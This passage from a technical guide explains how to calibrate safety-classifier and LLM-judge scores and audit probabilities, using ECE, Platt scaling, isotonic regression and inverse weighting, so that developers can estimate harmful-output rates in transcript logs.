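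*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six small open general-purpose language models on flagging about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and reports the error separately for harmful and harmless items. Overall, Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 16.8% and Qwen2.5-7B had one of 19.5%. On the harmless items alone, the figures were 26.4% and 13.9%, so Qwen would probably be the better calibrated of the two on a real log, where most items are harmless. This assumes that the log's harmless transcripts resemble the benchmark's, some of which were written to look suspicious.

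All six models were overconfident. To measure by how much, Hu divided each model's log-odds by the number that made its scores best fit the labels. These divisors ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With a divisor of 9, a score of 0.9999 corresponds to a probability of only 0.74.

Published ECE figures also depend on the set-up. Liu and colleagues found an ECE of 33.8% for WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while Lek and colleagues found 20.6% for the same model and dataset. The two teams probably differed in how they prompted the model or computed the error. A developer therefore has to measure calibration on its own log, with its own prompts.

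### Judges that state their confidence

Some developers use a general-purpose language model as a judge and have it state its confidence in words or numbers. Others use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible verdict words, or repeat the question and count the answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these measures are "not interchangeable", because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another. In Hu's tests, stated confidence was better calibrated than word probabilities for all six models, but word probabilities were better at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones.

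Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested fourteen judges on 350 deliberately difficult pairs of answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the judges' stated confidence ranged from 12% for Qwen3-235B to 74% for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o was right about half the time. Its ECE was 39% for stated confidence, 45% for word probabilities and 47% for confidence estimated by asking each question ten times.

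Errors are smaller on easier material. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested ten commercial models on checking 2,700 texts for factual support. With a plain scoring guide, their ECE, computed with equally full bins, ranged from 8.0% to 17.7%. Newer models did not always do better, with errors of 8.0% for GPT-4o and 12.7% for GPT-5.4. Adding a warning that the judge had been overconfident cut the error by about four percentage points on average, so editing a judge's prompt can change what its scores mean. Neither study used safety verdicts, so their figures are only a rough guide to how a safety judge would perform.

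Hsiao asked for confidence from 0 to 100, which is too coarse for rare harms if the judge answers in whole percentages. Such a judge cannot express a harm probability of 0.05% and has to answer 0% or 1%. If it answered 1% for every transcript in group A, the expected number of harmful transcripts there would come out as 9,900 instead of 495. Asking the same question ten times gives an even coarser score, with steps of ten percentage points.

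Word probabilities are much finer-grained, but they are becoming harder to get. According to Hsiao, Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, and OpenAI provides them only for some models and settings.

### When a model predicts the audit too well

Overconfidence is especially harmful in a model that estimates unrecorded audit probabilities, because the analyst divides by its estimates. For example, a decision tree that splits until every final branch holds one transcript predicts an audit probability of 1 for each audited transcript and 0 for each of the others. These predictions look the same as those produced by a true lack of *overlap*, in which some kinds of transcript had no chance of an audit.

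The analyst can tell the two apart by predicting for transcripts the model has not seen. They split the log into, say, five parts, fit the model on four and predict the fifth, then repeat this until every transcript has a prediction. If the tree only memorized the audit record, these predictions will not separate the audited transcripts from the rest. If they do, either staff followed a rule or a feature such as the ticket number reveals which transcripts were audited, and the analyst has to find out which by looking at the features and asking the staff.

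Gutman and colleagues made all their predictions on unseen data in this way. They chose each model's settings by the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, which is lower for calibrated predictions.

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

The simplest calibration test for a safety classifier is a *reliability diagram*, which groups transcripts by score and plots the share that is harmful in each group against the group's mean score. Calibrated scores give points on the diagonal. The two-group log gives one point at a score of 0.002 and a harm rate of 0.0005, and another at 0.9 and 0.3. Both lie below the diagonal, so the scores are too high. The first point's fourfold error is easy to see on logarithmic axes but not on ordinary ones, where the point lies almost on the diagonal.

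The ECE condenses the diagram into one number. For harm scores, with $N_b$ transcripts in bin $b$, a mean score of $\bar{s}_b$ and a harm rate of $\bar{h}_b$, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{h}_b - \bar{s}_b\big|.$$

In the two-group log, the ECE is $0.99 \times 0.0015 + 0.01 \times 0.6$, or about 0.0075. This is far below the errors of 10% to 20% for guard models, even though the mean score is three times the true rate. A useless classifier that scored every transcript zero would have an even lower ECE, equal to the harmful-output rate of 0.0035.

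The error is small because nearly all transcripts are harmless and have low scores, so the absolute gaps are tiny in the bins that hold most of the transcripts. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) describes this problem for medical data, where a large negative class can dominate the average. *TCE* (2023) found the same problem in a test on web pages, where several classifiers had a small ECE but a measure based on statistical tests indicated that none was well calibrated.

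For a model with a given degree of miscalibration, the measured ECE also tends to fall as the number of test items grows, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Chance differences between harm rates and scores add to the average gap, and they are larger in small samples. ECE figures from samples of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

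A classifier with an ECE of zero may still not be useful. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them of cats. A model that answers "cat" with 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. In the two-group log, giving every transcript a score of 0.003495 would also produce an ECE of zero, but the scores would not help auditors choose which transcripts to check.

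Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation*, make the distinction exact for estimated selection probabilities. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated audit probability and $\pi$ the true one, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{\pi}-\pi)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\pi \mid \hat{\pi})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[\pi \mid \hat{\pi}]-\hat{\pi})^2\big].$$

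The first term measures how much the true probability varies among transcripts with the same estimate. The second is the calibration error, which is the only one of the two that a calibration test can detect.

### An error measure for inverse weights

For audit probabilities, absolute differences are the wrong thing to measure. An estimate of 0.00005 is only 0.00015 away from a true value of 0.0002, but it makes the weight four times too large. van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, therefore use a chi-squared error based on ratios:

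$$\chi^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\bar{\pi}_i}{\hat{\pi}_i}-1\right)^2.$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the estimated audit probability of transcript $i$, and $\bar{\pi}_i$ is the average true audit probability of all transcripts with the same estimate.

The analyst wrongly computed the weights from recalibrated scores. The true audit probabilities were 4 times the analyst's figures in group A and 3 times in group B, so the chi-squared error is $0.99 \times 3^2 + 0.01 \times 2^2 = 8.95$, while the ordinary squared calibration error is only 0.000036.

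The measure penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate four times too low adds 9 to the average, but one four times too high adds only 0.56. This suits inverse weighting, because an underestimate can make a weight arbitrarily large.

The chi-squared error is also easy to check because it needs no harm labels. The analyst can estimate $\bar{\pi}_i$ by counting the audited transcripts, and in group A this estimate has a typical sampling error of 7%. The ratio inside the brackets is on average the group's total weight divided by its size, so this test formalizes the earlier advice to check that the weights in each group add up to the group's size. Like that check, it can miss biased selection, because the error can be zero even if staff skim the transcripts and favour harmful ones.

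### Using audited transcripts to test the scores

Testing a safety classifier requires harm labels, and the audit is the obvious source. The audit over-represents high scores, so the analyst has to correct for that in two places.

The bin sizes in the ECE must come from the full log. In the two-group log, group B makes up 1% of all transcripts but 82% of the audited ones, so using the audited counts would give an ECE of 0.49 instead of 0.0075.

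Estimating the harm rate within each bin also requires inverse weights if the audit probability varies inside the bin. Suppose one bin covers scores from 0 to 0.1 and holds 10,000 transcripts. 9 of the 9,000 transcripts with a score of 0.01 are harmful, as are 50 of the 1,000 with a score of 0.09. The bin's harm rate is 0.59% and its mean score is 1.8%, so the scores are about three times too high on average.

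If the audit probability is again 0.1 times the score, staff audit about nine transcripts of each kind. Their unweighted harm rate averages 2.55%. An analyst who compared this with the mean score of 1.8% would conclude that the scores are too low. Weighting the transcripts by 1,000 and 111 restores the expected harmful count of 59 out of 10,000. The calculation in each bin is the same as for the Hájek estimator.

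### The cost of checking the low scores

Weighting corrects the bias but does not make up for missing information. In group B, 900 audits are enough to estimate the 30% harm rate to within about three percentage points. In group A, the 198 audits will usually contain no harmful transcripts. That result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any harm rate up to 1.5%, so group A could hold almost 15,000 harmful transcripts instead of 495.

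The number of harmful transcripts found, $k$, determines how precisely the analyst knows a rare rate. When harm is rare, $k$ varies roughly like a Poisson count, and an approximate 95% interval runs from the estimated rate divided by $e^{1.96/\sqrt{k}}$ to the rate multiplied by it. To know the rate within a factor of two, the analyst needs

$$e^{1.96/\sqrt{k}} = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \left(\frac{1.96}{\ln 2}\right)^2 \approx 8.$$

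At a harm rate of 0.05%, finding 8 harmful transcripts takes about 16,000 audits, or 81 times as many as the plan assigns to group A. At a harm rate of 1%, 800 audits would be enough. Public benchmarks are also too small. The largest dataset that Liu and colleagues used had 2,853 items.

Showing only that the score of 0.002 is too high takes fewer audits. If the score were correct, a random sample of 1,500 transcripts from group A would have only about a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones, so finding none would be good evidence against it. But at the true rate of 0.05%, the chance of finding none is only 47%. Even if the analyst finds none, they learn only that the harm probability is probably below 0.2%, not whether it is 0.1%, 0.05% or 0.01%.

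## Recalibrating with Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and fits a function that turns each score into a better-calibrated probability. The function has only one input, so fitting it takes far less data than retraining the model. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Either can produce harm probabilities or audit probabilities, depending on which outcome the analyst fits.

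| | For harm probabilities | For audit probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Audit label: harmful or not | Audit indicator: audited or not |
| Data | Audited transcripts | Every transcript in the log |
| Input | Safety classifier's score | Prediction of a model trained on the audit record |
| Main use | Planning the next audit | Inverse weights when nobody recorded the audit probabilities |

An analyst who has the recorded audit probabilities needs only the first column.

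### Fitting Platt's curve

John Platt designed the method for support vector machines, a kind of classifier whose output can be any positive or negative number. If $z_i$ is the input for transcript $i$, the recalibrated probability is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp(Az_i+B)}.$$

$A$ is negative when a higher input means a higher probability. The analyst chooses $A$ and $B$ by maximum likelihood, which means picking the curve that makes the observed outcomes most probable. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, write this as minimizing

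$$F(A,B) = -\sum_i\big[t_i\log p_i+(1-t_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where the target $t_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, apart from a small adjustment explained below. They prove that $F$ is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. With $N_+$ transcripts that have the outcome and $N_-$ that do not, their procedure is as follows:

1. Start with $A=0$ and $B=\log\frac{N_-+1}{N_++1}$, which gives every transcript about the same probability as the overall share.
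2. Compute each $p_i$ and $r_i=p_i(1-p_i)$, and solve these two equations for the changes $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$:

$$\delta_A\sum_i r_iz_i^2+\delta_B\sum_i r_iz_i=-\sum_i z_i(t_i-p_i)$$

$$\delta_A\sum_i r_iz_i+\delta_B\sum_i r_i=-\sum_i(t_i-p_i)$$

3. Add the changes to $A$ and $B$. If $F$ does not fall enough, halve the changes and try again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both right-hand sides are almost zero.

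Any program for unpenalized logistic regression can do the same fit. In a custom implementation, the computer may round $1-p_i$ to zero when $p_i$ is very close to 1, and then the logarithm fails. Lin and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the terms of $F$ so that $1-p_i$ never appears. The exponential can also overflow, becoming too large for the computer to store. To prevent this, they use one of two equivalent forms for each term, depending on the sign of $Az_i+B$, so that the computer never takes the exponential of a positive number. On one of their two test datasets, Platt's original pseudo-code produced an average of 589 overflow errors per fit, while theirs produced none.

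The adjustment to the targets replaces 1 with $\frac{N_++1}{N_++2}$ and 0 with $\frac{1}{N_-+2}$. It keeps the curve from becoming infinitely steep, which is a risk when harm is rare. In the two-group log, a typical audit finds 270 harmful transcripts among 900 in group B and none among 198 in group A. With unadjusted targets, the best probability for group A is zero, so the search pushes the slope $A$ towards minus infinity and never converges.

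With the adjusted targets, the curve assigns a harm probability of 30.0% to group B and $1/830$, or 0.12%, to group A. The group A figure depends entirely on the number of harmless labels in the audit. If staff had labelled another 630 harmless transcripts in group B, the estimate for group A would have fallen to 0.07% without any new information about group A. Group A contains 990,000 transcripts, so a rate of $1/830$ implies 1,193 harmful ones, when the true number is 495.

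### Why the input should be the log-odds

Platt's input was an unbounded number, but a safety classifier's score lies between 0 and 1. The analyst can use the score itself as $z_i$ or convert it to log-odds first. Ballinari and Bearth (2025) point out in *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* that if the score itself is used, no choice of $A$ and $B$ leaves every score unchanged. If the scores are already calibrated, the fit makes them worse, and more data does not fix this.

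Log-odds avoid the problem. With $z=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, $A=-1$ and $B=0$, the formula returns the original score:

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-s}{s}}=s.$$

A fit on enough data will come close to these values if the scores were good to begin with.

Applying Platt scaling to the raw score can cause large distortions. Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5, all perfectly calibrated. If a Platt curve in the raw score is correct at 0.001 and 0.5, it gives a harm probability of 0.4% at 0.1, where the true probability is 10%. A maximum-likelihood fit would spread the error over the three scores but could not remove it.

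In the two-group log, Platt scaling can match the true harm probabilities exactly whether it is fitted to the raw score or to its log-odds, because two parameters are enough to fit two points. Between those points, the two curves differ. For a transcript with a score of 0.1, the log-odds curve ($A=-0.80$, $B=2.61$) predicts a harm probability of 1.2%, while the raw-score curve predicts 0.10%. If the next classifier update produces scores near 0.1, the choice of input will change the predictions about twelvefold.

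The choice matters even more for audit probabilities, because the analyst divides by them. Estimates of 0.0002 and 0.002 should lead to weights that differ by a factor of ten. But they differ by only 0.0018 as raw inputs, so a Platt curve gives them almost the same probability unless the curve is extremely steep.

Common software nevertheless uses the raw probability. The R package WeightIt's manual page *Calibrate Propensity Score Weights* describes a logistic regression with the estimated propensity score as the only predictor. Gutman, Karavani and Shimoni's code for *Improving Inverse Probability Weighting by post-calibrating its propensity scores* fits the same regression. Their Python example, unlike their R example, also passes the outcome to the calibration function instead of the treatment. In a log audit, copying this error would recalibrate audit probabilities against harm labels.

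A score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. If the analyst has the classifier's output from before it was converted to a probability, they can use that instead. Otherwise they have to move such scores slightly inwards, say to 0.000001 and 0.999999, and check that the result does not depend much on the exact values chosen.

*Temperature scaling* and *beta scaling* are variants of Platt scaling on log-odds with fewer and more parameters, respectively. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number, so it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and cannot turn group B's 0.9 into 0.3. Beta scaling fits a constant and separate coefficients for $\log s$ and $\log(1-s)$. Like Platt scaling on log-odds, it can leave scores that are already well calibrated unchanged.

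### Isotonic regression by hand

Platt's curve has a fixed shape, which may not match the true relation between score and harm. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm does not fall as the score rises. Among all functions with that property, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the outcomes.

The method for finding it is called *pooling adjacent violators*. The analyst sorts the items by score, treats each as its own block, and works upwards from the lowest. Whenever a block has a higher average outcome than the next one, the analyst merges the two and takes their joint average. If that average is lower than the previous block's, the analyst merges those two as well.

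In this example, ten items sorted by score have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The table shows the blocks after each step, with neighbouring blocks of equal value written as one.

| Items read so far | Latest outcome | Averages of the blocks, with their sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 (2 items) |
| 3 | 1 | 0 (2), 1 (1) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 (2), 1/2 (2) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 (2), 1/3 (3) |
| 6 | 1 | 0 (2), 1/3 (3), 1 (1) |
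| 7 | 0 | 0 (2), 1/3 (3), 1/2 (2) |
| 10 | 1 | 0 (2), 1/3 (3), 1/2 (2), 1 (3) |

Item 4 has a lower outcome than item 3, so the two merge and average 1/2. Item 5's outcome is below that average, so it joins them and brings the average down to 1/3. Items 6 and 7 merge in the same way. The recalibrated values are therefore 0 twice, 1/3 three times, 1/2 twice and 1 three times. They add up to 5, the number of items with outcome 1.

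A new transcript's score usually falls between the scores of two of these items. If both items are on the same step, the transcript gets that step's value. If they are on different steps, the analyst can either extend one step across the gap or, as Ballinari and Bearth do, connect the two with a straight line. With the straight line, a score halfway between those of items 5 and 6 gets 5/12. Scores outside the items' range take the value at the nearer end.

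If the outcomes are audit labels, the values are harm probabilities, and the zeros and ones at the ends are clearly too extreme for ten items. In the two-group log, isotonic regression returns the share of audited transcripts in each group that are harmful, which in a typical audit is 0 for group A and 30% for group B. Platt scaling estimated 1,193 harmful transcripts in group A and isotonic regression estimates none, but both estimates are based on the same 198 harmless labels.

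Klaassen and colleagues explain that the assumption of a rising probability needs to hold only on average over items with the same score. It can still fail, because some guard models give high "unsafe" scores to transcripts in which the deployed model refused a dangerous request. The transcripts with the highest scores may therefore be less harmful than those just below. Isotonic regression would merge the two ranges into one step, whose value would be right on average, but the recalibrated score would no longer separate them.

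*Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) cites work by Rüping showing that outliers strongly affect both isotonic regression and Platt scaling. For example, if a reviewer had wrongly marked item 1 as harmful, isotonic regression would merge the first five items, and that one mistake would raise the two lowest items from 0 to 2/5.

### Turning the steps into inverse weights

Now suppose the ten items are the whole log, sorted by a model's estimate of the audit probability, and the outcome is whether an item was audited. Staff audited items 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The recalibrated values are audit probabilities, and their inverses are the weights, which are 3, 2 and 1 on the upper steps and infinite on the lowest step, where the probability is zero.

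This will almost certainly happen in a real log, because few transcripts are audited. Ballinari and Bearth note that the lowest value is zero whenever the item with the lowest estimate did not receive the treatment, which here is an audit. Van der Laan and colleagues handle it by capping every weight at the largest weight among audited items, which is 3 in this example. They also mention requiring at least one audited item in every step instead, which would put items 1 to 5 in one step with a probability of 1/5.

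| Items | Audited | Isotonic value | Inverse | Weight with the cap | Weight with an audited item in every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None | 0 | Infinite | 3 | 5 |
| 3 to 5 | Item 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 and 7 | Item 6 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 to 10 | All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total weight of audited items | | | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The cap does not change the Horvitz–Thompson or Hájek estimate, because both use only the weights of audited items, and none of those was infinite. It makes the weights of unaudited items finite for methods that need them. In the last row, the audited items have a total weight of 8 in a log of ten, because no audited item represents items 1 and 2. Horvitz–Thompson counts these two as harmless, and Hájek gives them the same harmful rate as the other eight. Requiring an audited item in every step restores the total to 10, but item 3 then represents five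 transcripts, including two that ranked below everything staff audited.

How much this matters depends on how many transcripts lie on the zero step. The analyst should count them before applying the cap, because the capped weights will look equally reasonable whether there are few or many. In a log of a million transcripts, the zero step will contain about 5,000 on average if the audit probability is 0.0002 at the bottom of the ranking, but it may contain 990,000 if staff never read anything below a threshold.

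On every other step, the weights average to one. Suppose a step contains $m$ transcripts, of which staff audited $k$. The recalibrated probability is $k/m$ and the weight is $m/k$. Counting zero for each unaudited transcript, the average is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in\text{step}}a_i\,\frac{m}{k}=\frac{1}{m}\times k\times\frac{m}{k}=1.$$

In the step with items 3 to 5, for example, the three numbers are 3, 0 and 0. The total weight of the audited transcripts on each step therefore equals the number of transcripts in that step, so comparing total weight with group size can't reveal wrong weights when the groups are the steps themselves. The check is still useful for groups not used in the fit, such as languages or weeks.

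van der Laan and colleagues arrive at these weights by recalibrating the weights themselves instead of the probabilities. They start from the audit model's estimates and look for a function that never rises with the estimated audit probability and that minimizes

$$\sum_i\left[a_iw_i^2-2w_i\right],$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of transcript $i$. For a transcript with true audit probability $\pi$, the expected value of one term is

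$$\pi w^2-2w=\pi\left(w-\frac{1}{\pi}\right)^2-\frac{1}{\pi},$$

which is smallest when the weight is correct. On a step with $m$ transcripts and $k$ audits, the sum is $kw^2-2mw$, and its minimum is at $w=m/k$. That is the inverse of the isotonic value, so the analyst can run ordinary isotonic regression on the audit indicator and invert the result.

Their published code fits the steps with a boosted-tree program and requires at least 20 observations in each. That minimum suits medical studies in which a large share of patients receive the treatment. In group A, a step with 20 transcripts would have only about a 0.4% chance of including an audited one. An analyst who wants about 20 audited transcripts in every step would need to set the minimum to 100,000 transcripts for that group.

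### Which data to fit on

The calibration data must not include examples that trained the model. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) describes how a boosted model that separates its training examples perfectly ranks every negative one below every positive one, so isotonic regression on those examples has nothing to merge and returns only zeros and ones. These values reflect the model's fit to its training data and have little to do with new cases.

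For harm probabilities, this is easy to avoid if the safety classifier was trained on other data, because the developer can then use all 1,098 audited transcripts for recalibration. A developer that also trains the classifier on audit labels can set some labels aside or use *cross-fitting*, described earlier, which scores each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts.

scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, a guide to a widely used Python library, describes a variant in which each split has its own model and its own recalibration function. The library averages the resulting probabilities. If the user supplies a classifier that is already trained, the library cannot tell which data it learned from, and the user has to keep the two sets apart.

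For audit probabilities, the data are the whole log. Klaassen and colleagues describe four ways to divide it between the audit model and the recalibration function. The table applies each to the two-group log, using five parts except where the scheme calls for halves. The last column gives the average number of audited group A transcripts that each recalibration function can use.

| Scheme | Audit model learns from | Recalibration function learns from | Audited in group A |
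|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 400,000 transcripts | Another 400,000, then applied to the last 200,000 | 79 |
| Part by part | 800,000 | The remaining 200,000, which it then weights | 40 |
| Two halves | 500,000 | The other 500,000, which it then weights | 99 |
| Full sample | 800,000 at a time | All 1,000,000 scores together | 198 |

The nested scheme is the only one in which no transcript helps to determine its own weight. Klaassen and colleagues show that the others are acceptable if the recalibration function is simple enough. Isotonic regression fits a nondecreasing step function of a single number, so it cannot memorize the audit record as a decision tree can. For this reason, van der Laan and colleagues use the full sample. They cross-fit the audit model, pool its predictions and fit a single isotonic regression to all of them.

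Fitting and applying isotonic regression on separate data can give an audited transcript an infinite weight. In the full-sample scheme, an audited transcript always belongs to a step with at least one audit, so its weight is finite. Suppose the analyst leaves out item 3 of the ten and fits the rest. The four lowest remaining items are all unaudited and get a probability of zero. Item 3, which was audited, falls among them, so its weight is infinite, and so is the estimate if the transcript is harmful. Ballinari and Bearth ran into this problem when they used separate data. Capping the weight at the largest among the audited items in the fit would give item 3 a weight of 2.

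### Weighting labels that come from a tilted audit

Fitting the calibration model to the audit indicator uses the whole log and needs no weights. If the model is fitted to harm labels instead, it can use only the audited transcripts, and it needs sampling weights because the developer selected those transcripts unevenly. WeightIt's calibration function and most programs for logistic and isotonic regression accept such weights.

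In Platt scaling, the analyst multiplies each transcript's term in $F$ by its inverse weight. In isotonic regression, the analyst uses a weighted average for each block. Suppose item 3 has an inverse weight of 1,000, and items 4 and 5 have weights of 500 each. Only item 3 is harmful, so the block's value is 1,000/2,000, or 1/2, instead of the unweighted 1/3. The analyst has to apply the weights from the start because they can change which blocks merge.

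Weights are essential if anything besides the score affected selection. Suppose users reported 50 transcripts in group A, staff audited them all and found 20 harmful, and the random draw of 198 again found none. Without weights, the estimated harm probability at a score of 0.002 would be 20 out of 248, or 8%. With weights, each reported transcript counts once and each randomly drawn one counts 5,000 times, so the estimate is 20 out of 990,050, or 0.002%. This is well below the true 0.05% because the random draw happened to include none of the unreported harmful transcripts. Over many draws, the weighted estimates would average close to the true rate, while the unweighted ones would stay far too high.

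If selection for audit depended only on the score, the harmful share among audited transcripts with a given score is an unbiased estimate of the share in the log, even without weights. Weights then matter only because Platt scaling and isotonic regression both combine information from different scores. A Platt curve that does not fit everywhere will fit best where most of the data are, and without weights 82% of the data come from group B. Weighting shifts the fit towards the low scores that make up most of the log, but a single harmful label there, with a weight of 5,000, can move the whole curve. It is sensible to fit the curve both with and without weights. If the two curves differ by more than chance can explain, the shape of the curve is wrong or selection depended on something other than the score.

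### Choosing a method for the labels available

Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions than Platt scaling but needs more data. The scikit-learn documentation advises against using it with far fewer than 1,000 calibration samples because it then overfits. According to Klaassen and colleagues, its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. A curve with a fixed number of parameters, such as the sigmoid used in Platt scaling, needs only four times as many. However, Platt scaling converges to the best-fitting sigmoid, which may differ from the true relation between scores and probabilities.

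These sample sizes are misleading when harm is rare. The audit of the two-group log has 1,098 labels, enough by scikit-learn's standard, but every harmful one has a score of 0.9. When there are few harmful labels, or they occur at only a few scores, Platt scaling on log-odds is the safer choice, though its values at low scores are extrapolations. Isotonic regression becomes attractive when there are harmful labels throughout the range of scores. It also suits the audit indicator, which is known for every transcript, if staff audited some transcripts at every level of the ranking.

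*Venn–Abers calibration* is an intermediate choice. It fits isotonic regression twice for each new transcript, once assuming the transcript has the outcome and once assuming it does not. The two fits give the transcript probabilities $p_1$ and $p_0$, which the method combines as $p_1/(1-p_0+p_1)$. For a transcript that scores below all ten items in the example, $p_1$ is 1/3 and $p_0$ is 0, so the method gives 1/4, while isotonic regression gives zero.

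Ballinari and Bearth recommend choosing between calibration methods by Brier score, but this works less well for rare outcomes. In group A, estimating the harm probability at four times its true value raises the expected Brier score by only 0.45% but the expected log-loss by 19%. Log-loss on labels not used for fitting is therefore more informative for harm probabilities, while the chi-squared error of the weights tests audit probabilities more directly.

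### Coarse scores and classifier updates

A judge that answers in whole percentages gives many transcripts the same score. Before running isotonic regression, the analyst should combine all transcripts with the same score into one block, with their average outcome and total weight. Otherwise the result depends on how tied transcripts are ordered. Suppose transcripts 3 to 5 share a score, and the sort puts the harmful one last. The outcomes then read 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and isotonic regression gives the tied transcripts harm probabilities of 0, 0 and 2/3. Combining them first gives all three a probability of 1/3.

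No recalibration method can separate transcripts that share a score. If a judge assigns 0% to most of the log, recalibration gives all of those transcripts the same harm probability, even if some are far more dangerous than others. Distinguishing them requires a finer score or an additional feature.

A recalibration function is also specific to one version of the classifier. After replacing the classifier, the developer can refit the function without new audits by scoring the previously audited transcripts with the new version and reusing their labels, as long as the new version was not trained on them. Any inverse weights in the fit still come from the original draw.

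An update to the deployed model is different, because the old labels describe the old model's outputs. The harm probability at a given score may have changed, and the developer can measure the change only with new audits. While new labels are scarce, the developer can keep the old $A$ and refit only $B$, which multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor at every score. The best $B$ makes the recalibrated probabilities of the newly audited transcripts add up to the number of harmful ones among them, with both sums weighted if the audit sampled transcripts unevenly. Refitting $B$ is enough if the new model is uniformly more or less harmful. If it has become safer on obvious requests but not on subtle ones, $A$ has changed too, and the developer needs new labels at both high and low scores to detect this.

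## Whether recalibrated weights give better estimates

Recalibration brings estimated audit probabilities closer to the audit record, but the developer wants a better estimate of the harmful-output rate. The evidence on whether recalibration improves that estimate comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments from records of who happened to receive them. This evidence matters only when nobody recorded the audit probabilities.

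A treatment study usually aims to estimate the *average treatment effect*, which is the average outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the average if nobody did. Researchers see each person's outcome under only one of the two conditions, so they weight treated people by the inverse of their estimated probability of receiving the treatment, and untreated people by the inverse of their estimated probability of not receiving it. In an audit, the audited transcripts correspond to treated people, and the harmful-output rate corresponds to the average outcome if everyone received the treatment, so only the weights for treated people are needed. Errors in small treatment probabilities matter for audits as they do for treatment studies, but errors in probabilities near 1 mainly distort the weights of untreated people, which an audit does not use.

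Nearly all the evidence is from simulations, because only there do researchers know the true effect.

### Distorting the true probabilities and repairing them

Gutman and colleagues simulated datasets of 10,000 people in which the true treatment effect was 5 and four characteristics influenced both the chance of treatment and the outcome. They distorted the true treatment probabilities by multiplying their log-odds by a number between 0.25 and 3. Multipliers above 1 move probabilities towards 0 or 1, as an overconfident model does, and multipliers below 1 move them towards one half. The stronger the distortion, the further the estimated effect was from 5. Platt scaling reduced both the calibration error and the error in the estimated effect.

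Overconfidence harmed the estimates more than underconfidence did. When the team made the probabilities overconfident by doubling the log-odds, each 0.01 of calibration error that Platt scaling removed reduced the error in the estimated effect by a median of about 0.39. When they made the probabilities underconfident by halving the log-odds, the median reduction was about 0.09. Recalibration made no clear difference when they left the probabilities undistorted.

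The same asymmetry appears in the two-group log. Suppose nobody recorded the audit probabilities, and a model estimates them with log-odds twice their true values. Group A's probability of 0.0002 becomes 0.00000004, so each audited transcript from that group stands for 25 million, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate averages 250%. If the log-odds are halved instead, the estimate averages 0.11%, about a third of the true rate. In both cases, recalibrating against the audit record brings the two groups' probabilities back to about 0.0002 and 0.09, and the average estimate back to about 0.35%.

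This kind of error is the easiest to repair. The distortion kept the probabilities in the same order, so a function of the distorted probability alone could undo it. Errors in a model fitted to real data are harder to repair because the model also ranks some cases wrongly.

### Why miscalibrated probabilities can bias the estimate

If the analyst divides by an estimate $\hat{\pi}_i$ instead of the true audit probability $\pi_i$, the average error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is

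$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\theta}_{HT}\big]-\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\hat{\pi}_i}-1\right).$$

Harmless transcripts have $y_i=0$, so only wrong probabilities for harmful transcripts contribute to the error.

Deshpande and Kuleshov prove that for any uncalibrated model, some pattern of outcomes makes the inverse-weighted estimate wrong, however much data the analyst has. In their proof, the model assigns an audit probability of $q$ to a group of transcripts that are actually audited with a different frequency $p$, and only these transcripts are harmful. The estimate is then $p/q$ times the true rate. Calibration is therefore necessary for any guarantee that holds regardless of which transcripts are harmful.

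The theorem does not show that the estimate is wrong for a particular log. Suppose a model estimates group B's audit probability correctly but estimates group A's as 0.00005 instead of 0.0002. Group A's harmful transcripts then get four times their correct weight, and the estimate averages 0.50%. If group A had contained no harmful transcripts, the same mistake would not have changed the estimate. The Hájek estimator is also less sensitive to weight errors, because errors that multiply all weights by the same factor cancel.

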